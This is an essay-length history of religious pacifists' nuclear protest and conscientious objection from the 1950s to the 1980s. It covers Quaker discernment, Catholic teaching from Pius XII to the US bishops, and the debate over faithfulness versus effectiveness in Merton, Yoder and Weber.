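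In July 1959 Wilmer Young, a retired schoolteacher in his seventies who had never been in jail, crawled through a fence at the Mead Ordnance Base in Nebraska, where the Air Force was building a missile site. In a pamphlet about it, Young (1961) acknowledged that his reason for breaking the law was less obvious than that of seventeenth-century Friends who met for worship illegally, or of a young man who refuses the draft. He argued that older men and all women had nothing comparable to refuse except taxes, and that tax refusal happens out of sight. He told a story about a man who hears a child drowning in a field full of "keep out" signs and goes in anyway. At Mead, he wrote, people were preparing the means to kill millions of children.

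Young granted that the parallel was inexact. The man in the story gets the child out of the water, but Young could have climbed into the base every day for a year without removing a missile. His trespass could only draw attention, which he thought was reason enough because the press and radio ignored pacifists who did nothing dramatic. When a probation officer suggested that he write articles and give lectures instead, Young told him that pacifists had been doing that for twenty-five years, and that the fact that the officer had never heard of it proved his point.

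The trespass was not much more successful. An elderly heckler lost his balance near Young at the fence, and the Omaha paper reported a brawl. Young counted only two newspaper photographs in which the protesters' signs were legible.

### Was obstruction coercive?

Most of Young's friends disapproved of civil disobedience. In April 1957, Friends Journal (1957) had described a plan to sail into the British test area and prevent the tests as the work of "extremists". The magazine's collected reports of 1958 treated the *Golden Rule* with respect, but added that many Friends had been unsure from the start how the authorities and the public would react.

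Some of this concern was tactical, but other Friends objected on principle. The Friends Peace Committee's *The Use of Force in International Affairs* at least raised the issue by discussing nonviolent direct action in a chapter on kinds of force. The objection follows easily from the peace testimony. A protester who lies down in front of a truck forces the driver to either stop or kill someone, and relies on his decency to make him stop rather than asking him to reflect. Friends who believe that God can change the driver from within have reason to speak to him and then leave the decision to him.

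The *Golden Rule*'s sponsors tried to answer this. They said the crew meant to make a moral witness, exposing nobody else to injury and "refraining from any positive acts of interference with the tests". The distinction is a fine one, because officials who find a boat in a blast zone have to delay the test, remove the boat or kill the crew. The protesters who climbed the gate at Mead more clearly avoided interference, since they held up nobody's work and officers led them out by the arm. The activists who swam out to board nuclear submarines at their launching in New London, Connecticut, could less easily deny that they were interfering.

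Young used to think that a nonviolent protester must never make people angry, but he now thought that anger was often how people began to learn. He also said that he and his colleagues would gladly stop if anyone showed that they were doing harm, and that nobody had. But his best evidence of success was a report that the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, feared that demonstrations at a submarine base in Scotland would get out of hand. This would not have reassured a Friend who objected to coercion, since Macmillan was worried about disorder and his majority. Young also wanted ordinary people to find "powerful vetoes", which would work whether or not they persuaded anyone.

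### How Friends test a leading

Quakers approached such disagreements through discernment, a practice that tests whether a particular call to act is sound, because they had no bishop or creed to appeal to.

For Quakers, a call to break the law starts with a leading, an inward sense that God is asking a particular person to do a particular thing. Before they accept a strong feeling as a leading, they ask whether it lasts, brings calm, and fits with Scripture and with what Quakers have learned before. They are wary of a feeling that flatters the person who has it.

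The member may then ask for a clearness committee, a few Friends who sit with him or her in silence and ask questions but are not supposed to argue or give advice. The committee might ask someone who proposes to enter a missile base who will look after the children during a six-month sentence, whether a lawful protest would answer the same call, and how he or she will feel if no one notices. Quaker meetings had long appointed such committees to confirm that a couple were free to marry. The committees became common for other personal decisions only from the later 1960s, so the protesters of the 1950s mostly consulted people informally.

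A member who wants the meeting's backing takes the matter to its meeting for business, which Friends conduct as worship. People speak one at a time, with silences between, while a clerk listens for the sense of the meeting, the direction in which those present believe God is leading them. There is no vote, a majority is not enough, and one quiet remark can change the outcome. The clerk drafts a minute on the spot and reads it aloud, and members correct it until they can accept it. In the minute, the meeting may adopt the member's concern as its own, or only recognise the leading and offer prayer, money or help for the family. Secular protest groups later used much of this method to reach consensus, without the worship.

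Members who disagree can say so and stand aside, letting the minute go forward. If their objection is serious, the clerk normally postpones the decision, sometimes for years. The meeting then has no position, and whoever felt the leading must decide without its support.

Woolman had scruples about paying a tax. His journal, reproduced by CCEL, an online library of Christian classics, describes a committee of Friends who "were not all of one mind" about it. Refusing to pay might look like disloyalty and anger the rulers in England. After several adjournments, some of those who were content to pay withdrew. The rest wrote a letter of advice to Friends in Pennsylvania, and those who felt free to sign it did so, which let them follow their consciences openly without claiming to speak for everyone.

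Two centuries later the AFSC board took similar care with William Huntington, a board member who planned to sail on the *Golden Rule*. In January 1958 the board recorded that he and his companions "feel called of God in this venture", wording that leaves open whether God had called them. It placed the voyage in the tradition of individual Quaker witness and asked God's blessing on it. It also noted that nobody had asked AFSC to sponsor the project.

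### Wilmer Young's two decisions

Young's case shows more about how the decision affects the person making it, because he faced the same choice twice. Nebraska Studies' *Protest Against Nuclear War* reports that his group, Omaha Action, had told President Eisenhower it was their religious and patriotic duty not to remain passive spectators. Young went along expecting to drive a car or keep the accounts. At a meeting beside the base, everyone told the group what they would do. Fifteen said they would commit civil disobedience, and Young was somewhat surprised to hear himself say it too. He felt calm at once and never regretted the decision.

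He thought the decision came out of years of thought, talk and prayer since Hiroshima. He also believed that nobody can reason all the way to such a choice, because nobody can foresee the results, so one searches with the mind first and then waits. Still, this was a weak test by the standards of Quaker discernment, because the people listening had all come to Nebraska to protest. Half of Omaha's Quakers could have raised questions that nobody in that group would.

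The judge gave Young a suspended six-month sentence and a year's probation. Young refused probation, but the judge plainly didn't want to jail him and kept him on it anyway. To go to prison, he would have to enter the base again. He, Marjorie Swann (a mother of four) and a young man named Arthur Harvey gave themselves ten days to decide.

This time Young sought out people who were not part of the campaign. He took the dilemma to Friends he had long known at Paullina, Iowa. They were sympathetic, but none wanted to advise a second trespass, and they thought he might be satisfied with having made his position clear. He also visited his son Bill, who had once gone to prison for refusing to register for the draft and did not feel like discouraging him. Young's wife was strongly against a second trespass, and he gives her feeling as the main reason he stayed out of the base.

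Swann and Harvey went in and served prison terms. Young later judged that he and Swann had each been right for themselves, though he suspected he might be rationalising, and he acknowledged that her protest had moved many more people. Two people with the same reasons could reach opposite decisions because discernment was a way to find out whether God wanted this act from each of them, rather than whether trespassing at Mead was right in general. Young had to consider his age and his marriage, while Swann had children and a husband willing to care for them.

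That makes it useful for catching haste, vanity and neglect of one's family, but less useful for catching mistakes about the world. Young quoted the English scientist and novelist C. P. Snow, who said that without restrictions on nuclear arms some bombs would certainly go off within ten years, and that a sane man prefers a risk to a certainty. The arms race continued despite a partial test ban in 1963, yet nobody used a nuclear weapon in those ten years. Friends who also trusted Snow would not have corrected Young, however closely they questioned his motives.

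### Norman Morrison and Roger LaPorte

In November 1965 two men died by self-immolation in protest against the Vietnam War. Norman Morrison was 31 and the executive secretary of Stony Run Friends Meeting in Baltimore. Roger LaPorte, who died a week after him, was a 22-year-old student and a volunteer at the Catholic Worker in New York. Their protests were not directly about nuclear weapons. But both men belonged to communities that honoured people who suffered for conscience, and those communities now had to decide what they thought of the two deaths.

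Morrison had a theological degree and had joined the Quakers in 1959, according to his widow, Anne, in Friends Journal's *Remembering Norman Morrison*. The couple had demonstrated, written letters and refused to pay federal taxes, according to Baltimore magazine. On the day he died, they talked about what else anyone could do to stop the war. Anne remembered telling him that all she knew was "that we mustn't despair" (WETA, *The Fire of Norman Morrison*, 2018). He did not tell her what he was considering. He seemed quite calm to her, which was one of the signs by which Young had recognised a true leading.

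Time reported that the death troubled Friends both as a suicide and as a pacifist protest. Quaker doctrine did not specifically condemn suicide, and most Friends left the judgement to God but made clear that they shared his opposition to the war.

The Catholic Workers had to reckon with a firmer rule against suicide. LaPorte lived another day and a half and, Time also reported, sent his friends the message "I want to live". In The Catholic Worker's *Suicide or Sacrifice?* (1965), Day reported that he had confessed to a priest and made an act of contrition in a clear voice, and she concluded that he had known he was wrong to take his own life. She called it a "sad and terrible act" but insisted that he had meant to love God and his brother. She tried to explain what he did through the Catholic idea of victim souls, people who offer their suffering to God for the sake of others.

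Her examples do not quite fit, because the priests she describes had offered their lives and then fallen ill, leaving it to God whether to accept. She also cited a more relevant article by the Jesuit theologian Karl Rahner on how hard it is to pin down a person's intentions and how often motives we are unaware of influence us. Quakers question one another before an action for much the same reason.

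Thomas Merton, a Trappist monk whose essays on peace many Catholic Workers admired, was much harsher. He asked the Catholic Peace Fellowship, which several of them had founded the year before, to remove his name from its sponsors. He did not blame the group for LaPorte's death, but he thought something in the peace movement had gone badly wrong. Jim Forest, the group's secretary, persuaded him to stay. On 16 November a correspondent at Bellarmine College in Kentucky told Merton that his letter to Forest had been painful but necessary, because "a moral brake has to be applied" before others felt the urge to make a dramatic witness. The correspondent pressed Merton to say the same publicly in The Catholic Worker, which reached the people most at risk. The paper returned to the subject the following year.

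A clearness committee is a check of this kind. Friends who knew Morrison might well have recognised despair where he felt certainty, but they never had the chance. Members must choose to bring a leading to others, and someone who is already sure may see no need. After 1980 the Plowshares groups required participants in an action to go through long shared preparation first.

### When the group is wrong

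A group can also hold back someone who is right. Friends around Philadelphia disowned (expelled) Benjamin Lay in the 1730s for his furious attacks on Quaker slaveholders, and they did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776. On war, some meetings preferred to avoid conflict among their members. Friends had disowned members for fighting in the American Revolution and the Civil War, but during the Second World War *Time* reported that a Long Island meeting had recorded in its minutes its equal respect for members in the army and for conscientious objectors. Everyone could support that statement because it let each member decide whether to fight.

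Defenders of the practice can answer that a meeting's silence doesn't forbid anything. Woolman went on refusing the tax, and Young could have gone back into the base with the affection of the Paullina Friends, even though they wouldn't advise it. This freedom protects dissenters, but it offers less protection to those who depend on the group. The practice also favors people with a gentle temperament. Woolman opposed slavery as firmly as Lay did, but he spent years visiting slaveholders privately and speaking gently, and meetings listened to him. Lay was right about slavery a generation before most meetings were, and enslaved people suffered for the delay.

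## Catholic teaching makes room for pacifism, 1956–1976

Unlike a Quaker, a Catholic who refused to fight could not be sure that his church allowed it, because its officials disagreed. *Pax* (Flessati, 1991), a history of the small British Catholic peace society of that name, gives two examples from the summer of 1956. The head of the Catholic Missionary Society wrote that a Catholic could consider all modern war immoral in practice, but a Swiss bishop told army chaplains that Catholic teaching did not support conscientious objection. When a Catholic newspaper replied that the bishop's ruling applied only in his diocese, Charles Thompson, who edited the society's bulletin, asked how objection could be moral in one diocese and not in another.

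### Pius XII and the Catholic conscript

Pius XII gave his 1956 Christmas message on 23 December, seven weeks after Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising. In the Italian text from the Holy See (1956), he spoke of tanks crossing borders to force a way of life on peoples who loathed it. He said that a nation might have to defend itself against such an attack, and that war would not be illicit if every effort to avert it had failed and the defenders had some hope of success. A freely elected parliament and government would not be acting immorally, he said, if in extreme need and by legitimate means they took the defensive measures they judged necessary. In that case, a Catholic citizen "cannot invoke his own conscience in order to refuse to serve", in the English version that Flessati quotes.

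This ruled out pacifism as a ground for refusing service in a democracy's defensive war. It left a little more room for a Catholic who accepted just war theory, since he could deny that the need was extreme or the enemy's attack unjust. But Pius had left it to the government to judge which measures were necessary, so a conscript who disagreed would be contradicting a judgement the Pope had entrusted to others. Pius did not discuss conscripts under a dictatorship or tell soldiers to obey every order. In the same message he also called for general disarmament, with United Nations aircraft photographing each country's arsenals.

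These limits did little to reassure pacifists. Martin Corbin of the *Catholic Worker* complained that Catholics could apparently be conscientious objectors under Soviet rule but not in a Western democracy. Brocard Sewell, a British priest, thought the Pope had granted democratic governments a practical infallibility, only weeks after Britain's elected government had attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal. The secretary of War Resisters International reported that some Catholic members were leaving his organisation and others were leaving the church. Flessati points out that people often quoted the sentence without its conditions. Even so, Pius had not gone as far as the Jesuit Father Messineo. According to Time's *Moral Absentees*, Messineo accused objectors of a "Lucifer-like sin of pride", grave error or a complete misunderstanding of God's laws.

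### One sentence of *Pacem in Terris*

Pius's successor, John XXIII (1963), wrote in paragraph 127 of *Pacem in Terris*, an encyclical addressed to "all men of good will" as well as to Catholics, that people were turning against war chiefly because modern arms were so destructive. The next sentence became famous in an English version that the Vatican issued at once, in which the Pope found it "hardly possible to imagine" that war in the atomic era "could be used as an instrument of justice". This sounds like the end of just war theory, and the editors of Commonweal (1963), who welcomed the encyclical as revolutionary, wondered whether it was, but they were "not certain on this point".

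The official Latin is narrower: *alienum est a ratione, bellum iam aptum esse ad violata iura sarcienda* (literally, "it is alien to reason that war is now suited to repairing violated rights"). In a second English version, the Pope accordingly denies that war is "a fit instrument with which to repair the violation of justice". According to a note in the American bishops' edition of John XXIII's text, its editors made many changes to match the Latin, some of them important.

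The difference matters because theologians had traditionally recognised three just causes for war: to avenge a wrong, to recover stolen property and to repel an attack in progress. A government can only repair a right that someone has already violated. The Jesuit John Courtney Murray therefore took the Pope to be ruling out the first two causes but not self-defence, and the Protestant ethicist Paul Ramsey found that the Latin supported this reading. Kane (1999), in *John XXIII and Just Cause for Modern War*, defends it against James Douglass, a young Catholic theologian who saw the encyclical as a move towards pacifism. Kane notes that John had served as an army sergeant and chaplain, praised soldiers' sacrifices and constantly cited Pius XII. If John had meant to abolish the right of self-defence, which every earlier pope had accepted, he would surely have argued for doing so.

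Kane is probably right that John was not a pacifist, although the evidence is more mixed than the grammar alone suggests. A later article in Commonweal describes the Latin as a translation from an Italian original, so a single Latin verb may reveal little about what John meant. Kane also concedes that a pope would not normally discuss war without clearly affirming self-defence. And John's stated reason, the destructive power of the weapons, applies to a defensive nuclear war as much as to any other. But in the next paragraph he accepted that governments were sincere when they claimed to arm only to deter aggression. He wanted the arms race to stop, but he did not accuse them of sin for taking part in it.

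### Pacifists at the Council

The world's Catholic bishops met in Rome for the Second Vatican Council from 1962 to 1965. Dorothy Day went there in 1963 with Mothers for Peace, a group that included women from Hiroshima. In *They Were Speaking to Us*, Day (1963) describes the group's audience with John XXIII among a vast crowd in St Peter's. She reported in The Catholic Worker that she told Vatican officials she hoped the Council would discuss the morality of war.

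Dorothy Day returned to Rome in September 1965 for the final session of the Second Vatican Council, sailing on a liner that carried thirty-five bishops. In her November column for The Catholic Worker, she recalls talking to one of them, Mark McGrath of Panama, about Schema 13, the draft that became the Council's statement on the modern world. She gave him a pacifist journal to read.

On 1 October Day joined nineteen other women in a convent on the edge of Rome, where they lived on water for ten days. Chanterelle had started the fast; her husband, Lanza del Vasto, led a nonviolent community called the Ark. The women kept silence in the mornings, and one of them was always praying in the chapel. They fasted to ask the Holy Spirit to enlighten the bishops, not as a hunger strike, although Day certainly hoped to influence the debate. Maximos, a patriarch, had promised to speak for peace in the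 Council and outside it. Day also offered her hunger for victims of famine, and suffered pains in her bones that disappeared when she ate again.

Others lobbied more conventionally. Douglass, who taught at Bellarmine College in Kentucky, spent his time visiting bishops. Eileen Egan, who worked for Catholic Relief Services, came to Rome on her holiday and visited the women during the fast. The sociologist Gordon Zahn, a Catholic conscientious objector in the Second World War, had written a life of Franz Jägerstätter, an Austrian farmer whom the Nazis beheaded in 1943 for refusing to fight in Hitler's army. Thomas Roberts, an English Jesuit and retired archbishop of Bombay, prepared a speech to the Council about Jägerstätter but could not get permission to deliver it, so he gave it at a press conference. He wore a fragment of Jägerstätter's bone in the cross on his chest.

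Jägerstätter was a shrewd choice. He had refused to fight in one unjust war, so a bishop could admire him without becoming a pacifist. His government was a dictatorship fighting a war of conquest, so Pius's 1956 statement did not apply to him. But he had decided alone, against the advice of his clergy, and if he was right, a layman following his conscience could see what his bishop had missed.

Gallagher, in *Let Us Now Praise Gordon Zahn*, calls the lobbying intense, but its effect is harder to judge. The paragraphs on war and conscientious objection that Day discussed with McGrath were in the draft before the women began their fast, so by October 1965 the pacifists were partly defending gains that they or others had made earlier.

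### What the pacifists won and lost

The bishops issued the finished document, *Gaudium et Spes*, on 7 December 1965. In section 78 (Holy See English text, 1965), they praise people who renounce violence in defending their rights and use methods open to the weak, provided they can do so "without injury to the rights and duties of others". The proviso is demanding because refusing to defend one's neighbours might injure them, even if refusing to defend oneself injures nobody else. A pacifist has to show that he can protect his neighbours without violence, or that armed protection would do them greater harm.

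In section 79, the bishops call it criminal to order actions that deliberately violate the natural law, above all the extermination of a people, and add that "blind obedience cannot excuse those who yield". They give their highest praise to those who openly resist such commands. They are more guarded about conscientious objectors, writing that it "seems right" for laws to make humane provision for people who refuse to bear arms for reasons of conscience, provided they serve the community in some other way. Nine years earlier Pius had denied such people any appeal to conscience in a defensive war, a position the bishops neither repeated nor retracted.

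The council then condemned any act of war aimed indiscriminately at destroying whole cities and their populations as "a crime against God and man himself". The Jesuit John Ford had reached essentially the same conclusion in 1944, but it was then only his opinion, and the council made it official teaching. The condemnation did not rest on pacifism, and a general who attacked only military targets could accept it in full.

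The pacifists got much less from the bishops on deterrence. Section 81 observed that many people considered it the most effective way to keep "peace of a sort". The bishops declined to say whether those people were right ("Whatever be the facts about this method of deterrence"), but they condemned the arms race as an "utterly treacherous trap". They wanted disarmament to come by agreement and at an equal pace, "not unilaterally indeed". They also upheld a government's right to defend its people when peaceful means had failed, and called soldiers who did their duty properly "agents of security and freedom".

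An officer who fired a missile at a city would therefore commit a crime. The bishops did not say whether he also did wrong by standing ready to fire it if ordered, or whether other citizens did wrong by paying for it.

### Permission, duty and lawbreaking

Whether the Council endorsed pacifism is a separate question from whether it endorsed civil disobedience. A church may permit individuals to be pacifists without requiring pacifism of all Christians, and it may do either without permitting anyone to break the law.

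The Council clearly moved towards permitting pacifism, but it did not support the view that pacifism binds everyone, since it praised soldiers and granted governments a right to armed defence. The essay *Catholic Pacifism* concludes from *Gaudium et Spes* that it does not conform to the church's teaching to say a Christian may never use violence, even to defend legitimate rights.

Catholic pacifists disagreed about whether pacifism was required of every Christian. In 1957 some British Catholics tried to form their own group inside the mostly non-Catholic Fellowship of Reconciliation, and proposed a version of its statement of principles that Catholics could sign. Flessati recounts that the Fellowship rejected this version because it did not say that all war was unlawful for a Christian. Thompson had also found confusion within Pax, where some members thought pacifism was a special vocation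 for a few and others thought ordinary morality forbade modern war for everyone. Zahn regarded pacifism as the normative Christian position, according to a tribute in the magazine America.

A Catholic who judged that no modern war could meet the just-war conditions would also have to refuse to fight, but because of the facts about weapons rather than a rule against violence as such. The American bishops did not present pacifism and just war theory as a pair until 1983.

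Neither pacifism nor just-war teaching settles when someone may break a law. A pacifist might obey every law that did not make him fight, and someone who accepts just wars might still go to prison over an unjust war. In *Pacem in Terris*, John XXIII taught that a law contrary to the moral order does not bind the conscience, citing the apostles who obeyed God rather than men. The Council was more cautious. Section 74 allows citizens to defend their rights against a government that oversteps its authority, within the limits of natural law and the Gospel, but says they should not protest against what the common good objectively requires. The New York judges who compared an air-raid drill to a lifeboat drill could have quoted that line to Day. She would have answered that preparing people for nuclear war did not serve the common good, and the text does not settle that disagreement.

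The Council's appeal for laws to protect objectors also leaves open what an objector should do where no such law exists.

### The American bishops and the draft

The question was urgent in the United States, which was drafting men for Vietnam. American law exempted people whose religious training and belief led them to oppose all war. A Catholic pacifist often had trouble persuading his draft board that Catholic training could lead him to that belief, since the board knew that his church accepted just wars. A Catholic who applied just war theory and concluded that the Vietnam War was unjust was a selective objector, and the law did not exempt him. A writer in Commonweal observed that some Catholics could not win recognition precisely because they had followed their church's traditional teaching.

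Catholic peace activists tried to correct the draft boards. *Catholics and Conscientious Objection* (Forest, 1966) was a short guide for young men, and the Catholic Peace Fellowship had printed more than 300,000 copies by the end of the war. It carried the imprimatur (official permission to publish) of Francis Spellman, the Archbishop of New York, who strongly supported the war.

In *Human Life in Our Day*, a pastoral letter of November 1968, the bishops asked Congress to allow selective objection, so that men could refuse a war they considered unjust, without fear of prison or loss of citizenship, if they performed some other service. They also asked for an end to the peacetime draft. In a statement the following year, which the USCCB republishes, a division of their conference complained that objectors met opposition from people who should have been counselling them, and that some did "menial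 and degrading" work as a test of sincerity. The division urged every diocese to provide draft information and advice.

The U.S. Catholic bishops made their clearest statement on conscientious objection in October 1971, in the USCCB's *Declaration on Conscientious Objection and Selective Conscientious Objection* (1971). They declared that a Catholic could object "to war in general or to a particular war" on the basis of his religious training and belief. They wrote this for draft boards and used the boards' own legal formula. They also called both kinds of objection signs of "a sound moral awareness".

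This went well beyond the Council's "it seems right". It is also hard to reconcile with Pius XII's message, at least in the case of pacifists, who would refuse to serve even in the defensive war he had described. The bishops did not mention that message. They repeated that the church had traditionally upheld a duty to serve when the community's survival was at stake, but did not explain how a man could have that duty and also be free to refuse it. One answer is that the duty is to serve the community, which he can do without a weapon.

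They presumed that most men who had already broken the law were sincere, "especially" those ready to suffer for their convictions, and asked officials to consider an amnesty for selective objectors in prison. They also said that men who had left the country should have a chance to return and serve in some other way. However, they did not tell anyone to resist the draft.

By then, conscientious objection had become much more common among American Catholics. Visualising Peace's *Catholic Conscientious Objection during World War II* (2023) summarises research by the historian Patricia McNeal, who found only four recorded Catholic objectors in the United States during the First World War. During the Second World War, most other Catholics still found Catholic objectors such as Zahn odd. By the Vietnam War, Catholics made up an unusually large proportion of objectors. New Church teaching contributed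 to the increase, but so did the war itself, which gave many young men who were not pacifists a reason to look for grounds to refuse.

### Pax Christi USA

In 1972 Zahn and Egan founded an American section of Pax Christi. The encyclopedia article *Pax Christi USA* says they won the support of two bishops, Thomas Gumbleton of Detroit and Carroll Dozier of Memphis, and then affiliated with the international movement. The organisation struggled at first. The University of Notre Dame Archives' *Pax Christi USA* catalogues a 1974 reassessment of it by Zahn and describes Dozier's letters from 1974 and 1975 as dating from its "beginning". *America* credits Zahn with helping to resurrect it.

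Members of Pax Christi USA met in Dayton, Ohio, in November 1975 and held a second national assembly in 1976. Day and her friends had refused to take part in the 1955 drill only as individual Catholics. Pax Christi USA could not speak for the church either, but its supporters included bishops, and by 1992 it had over 12,000 members.

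## Acting without expecting success, 1965–1983

By the end of 1965, a Catholic who refused to fight had some support from the world's bishops, but it was unclear whether his refusal would do any good. The United States kept sending troops to Vietnam, and Jim Forest of the Catholic Peace Fellowship was worn out. On 15 February 1966, three months after Roger LaPorte's death, he wrote to Thomas Merton that he felt "like an ant climbing a cliff", with an avalanche roaring in the distance, and that he wondered whether anyone was listening.

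Merton's reply became a classic statement of the view that Christians should judge an act by its faithfulness to God rather than its results. William Stringfellow, John Howard Yoder and Stanley Hauerwas defended versions of this view over the next seventeen years. None of them was writing only about nuclear weapons, but nuclear protesters especially needed the idea because trespassing at a missile base, as Wilmer Young had admitted, removes no missiles, while a man who refuses the draft keeps at least one soldier out of the army.

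### Merton's letter

Forest prints both sides of the exchange in *Thomas Merton's Letter to a Young Activist*. Merton first guessed that Forest was simply tired, then told him, "do not depend on the hope of results". Merton warned that peace work might achieve nothing, or even the opposite of what Forest intended. As Forest got used to this, he would focus more on "the value, the rightness, the truth of the work itself", and care more about particular people than about ideas.

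Merton was partly consoling Forest, but he was also making an argument. He thought Americans were destroying Vietnam because they could not bear to doubt their own know-how, and that a protester who had to get results shared this obsession. He also suspected that Forest was using his witness to build an identity as protection "against nothingness, annihilation". Merton believed that any good Forest did would come from letting God's love use him.

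In the letter, Merton predicted flatly that the Fellowship would not stop the war or change many Catholics' minds, but he thought Forest would probably begin "the laborious job of changing the national mind". The best-known version, which Robert Ellsberg trimmed for *The Catholic Worker* after Forest had quoted the letter in a 1978 book, omits both predictions. Without them, Merton sounds more serene and less interested in the outcome than he was.

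In his commentary, Forest says people have to hope their actions will have some effect, but those who depend on success find it harder to persevere. He compares peace workers to the masons who laid the foundations of cathedrals they would never see roofed. The masons could reasonably expect others to finish the job, whereas Merton could offer Forest only the belief that God was making something good out of the work "in some way we cannot see".

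### Stringfellow on the principalities and powers

Stringfellow, an Episcopalian lawyer, explained why results were so hard to get by drawing on Ephesians 6, where Christians struggle against "principalities" and "powers" rather than flesh and blood. Sojourners' *Shadow Mirror and Mime* credits him with reviving the theology of these powers in the United States. It traces his interest to his friends and legal clients in Harlem, who experienced the mafia and its drug dealers as a predatory force invading their families.

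In *An Ethic for Christians and Other Aliens in a Strange Land* (1973), which he dedicated to Merton, Stringfellow identified the principalities with institutions, systems, ideologies and above all nations. He regarded them as creatures in their own right, fallen like human beings and serving death. American churches, both liberal and evangelical, assumed that society would improve as more individuals changed their minds. Stringfellow called this "a social ethic of osmosis". It ignored the principalities, and he thought any social change that relied on "mere human action" was doomed.

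A reader who does not believe in demons can still recognise what Stringfellow was describing. Every engineer, senator and officer involved with a missile might privately dread it and still build it, because each has a job to do and someone else would replace anyone who quit. But "doomed" is too strong. New York's air-raid drills ended after mothers and students, using only human action, made them very difficult to enforce. Stringfellow could fairly answer that the arms race continued without the drills.

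He still thought Christians should practice "living humanly in the midst of death", which *Living Humanly* (2017) explains as an ethic of defiance. Christ's resurrection has broken the hold of death, so a person can already live as though the powers do not own him. On this view, which depends on the resurrection having happened, someone who refuses to cooperate with a nuclear weapon has already won a kind of freedom, whatever happens to the weapon.

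### Yoder's argument, premise by premise

Yoder, a Mennonite theologian, made the most careful case. He had been working on it since a lecture in the Netherlands in 1953, and his best-known version is the last chapter of *The Politics of Jesus* (1972). The chapter is about the Book of Revelation, in which a slain lamb is the only one worthy to open the sealed scroll of history. Harder (2007), in *The Dichotomy Between Faithfulness and Effectiveness*, quotes its main steps, which come to roughly this:

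1. Nobody can steer history. People do not see causes and effects clearly enough, and they do not know enough to choose a goal for everyone else.
2. Even if they could steer it, Christians should follow the pattern of Jesus, who accepted the cross when he could have sought power.
3. God raised Jesus from the dead, so the final victory of good depends on God and not on human control.
4. Christians should therefore judge an act by whether it reflects the love that Jesus showed on the cross, and not by whether it is likely to succeed.

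An atheist could accept the claim that nobody can steer history. Barkley (2012), in *The War of the Lamb*, attributes the difficulty to the "plethora of free agents" involved. Yoder (1954), in *Peace Without Eschatology?*, the printed text of his Dutch lecture, gave another reason, which is that sin distorts people's estimates. He observed that the "lesser evil" argument should rule out most wars, but in practice churches used it to approve whichever war their own nation was preparing.

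This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but not to ignore results. A doctor who cannot promise a cure should still prescribe the better drug. Yoder himself made judgements about what works, maintaining in the same lecture that "sectarians" who seemed irresponsible had contributed more to history than the strategists had. His argument must therefore rest mostly on his other premises.

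The premise about the cross does require Christian belief. Yoder writes that Jesus "gave up every handle on history", refusing every political short cut offered to him from his temptation in the desert to his last night in Gethsemane. That is a powerful reason to do the same if Jesus shows what God is like, but people who think he was only an admirable man can admire him without copying him. Many Christians also reject the premise as Yoder uses it, because they believe that Jesus died to save the world, which nobody else can do, and that a parent or a president has people to protect.

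Yoder's argument depends most on belief in the resurrection, which connects obedience with victory once he has rejected the ordinary connection between an act and its effects. He borrowed a comparison from the theologian Oscar Cullmann. After the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies were relatively sure of winning, although the fighting went on for months. Christians likewise live between God's decisive victory and the end of the war. The cross would be a noble defeat without the resurrection, but Christians also need the cross as a pattern to follow, because God's coming victory alone gives nobody a reason to do anything in particular, let alone go to prison.

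Hauerwas, a Methodist theologian whom Yoder had persuaded, was more concerned with the community than with the single act. In *The Peaceable Kingdom* (1983), he argued that the church's first social task is to be the church, a people who live truthfully and peaceably, and that Christians should stop assuming it is up to them to make history come out right. In *When the Politics of Jesus Makes a Difference* (1993), he added that such a community remembers martyrs rather than heroes, who usually have to accomplish something. Martyrs only have to be faithful, but they need people who understand what they were faithful to, so a protester who expects no results is in a much weaker position without such a community.

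### Yoder's sexual abuse

Yoder sexually abused women for many years while writing and teaching about nonviolence. The historian Rachel Waltner Goossen documented this in the *Mennonite Quarterly Review* in 2015. Two mental health professionals who had worked with him during his church's disciplinary process believed he had violated more than a hundred women, in ways ranging from harassment to, more rarely, intercourse. He described some of this behaviour to the women as an experiment in Christian ethics.

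In 1993 Hauerwas mentioned the disciplinary process only in a parenthesis, where he treated Yoder's submission to it as proof of Yoder's commitment to nonviolence. Hauerwas later acknowledged that he had not taken the harm to the women seriously enough. Some scholars have stopped using Yoder's work, while others still use it but ask whether the abuse and the theology are connected.

Yoder's wrongdoing does not invalidate his argument, but it makes parts of it look worse. He wrote in 1954 that God's love lets people sin against one another without crushing the sinner, and he called this "divine patience, not complicity". A church that took the same attitude to a powerful man within it would be sacrificing his victims. Yoder also held that a theology should be visible in the life of a community, so he could hardly object to readers who judge his own theology partly by that standard.

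### Weber's two ethics

The German sociologist Max Weber had described the underlying disagreement half a century earlier in a lecture to students in Munich, published in 1919 as *Politics as a Vocation*. He contrasts an ethic of conviction, which his English translators call an ethic of "ultimate ends", with an ethic of responsibility. Someone who follows the first "does rightly and leaves the results with the Lord", while someone who follows the second has to answer for the foreseeable results of his actions, including those that come about because other people are foolish or wicked.

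His example is a revolutionary trade unionist who is unmoved when shown that his action will strengthen the reactionaries and make his own class worse off. The unionist wants to keep alive the protest against an unjust order, and if the result is bad, he blames the world, or God for making people stupid.

Weber respected the Sermon on the Mount but thought people had to accept all of it or none. A man who truly followed it would not even go on strike, because a strike is a form of compulsion. Some Quakers had similar doubts about boarding submarines. But Weber thought politics works through force, so a politician who will not resist evil by force is "responsible for the evil winning out". Reinhold Niebuhr later accused Christian pacifists of much the same irresponsibility.

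Yoder replied that the word "responsibility" begs the question. He agreed that Christians were responsible for society but denied that this required a willingness to go to war. If a nation refuses to fight and a tyrant takes over, "tyranny is the tyrant's fault, war would be ours". He rejected the idea that letting an evil happen is as bad as committing it. Most people accept some difference between the two, though few would make it as large as Yoder did when the evil is very great and easy to prevent.

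Weber concludes that the ethics of conviction and responsibility supplement each other in a mature person. Near the end he describes such a person, who has felt the full weight of the consequences and still reaches a point where he says, "Here I stand; I can do no other." The speaker in *Speak Truth to Power* uses almost the same words, but without thinking about the consequences first.

### An invented example

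Suppose a woman is thinking of trespassing at a missile base. If she does it, she will certainly spend three years in prison, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that her protest will persuade the government to retire the missile. All numbers in this example are made up.

An expected-value reasoner multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose retiring the missile would reduce the chance of a war that kills 100 million people by 1 in 10,000. On average, that would save 10,000 lives, or 400,000 years of life if each victim would have lived another forty years. Her protest has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the missile retired, so it is worth forty years of life. If she counts a year in prison as a year lost, that is much more than the three years she would lose, so she should go.

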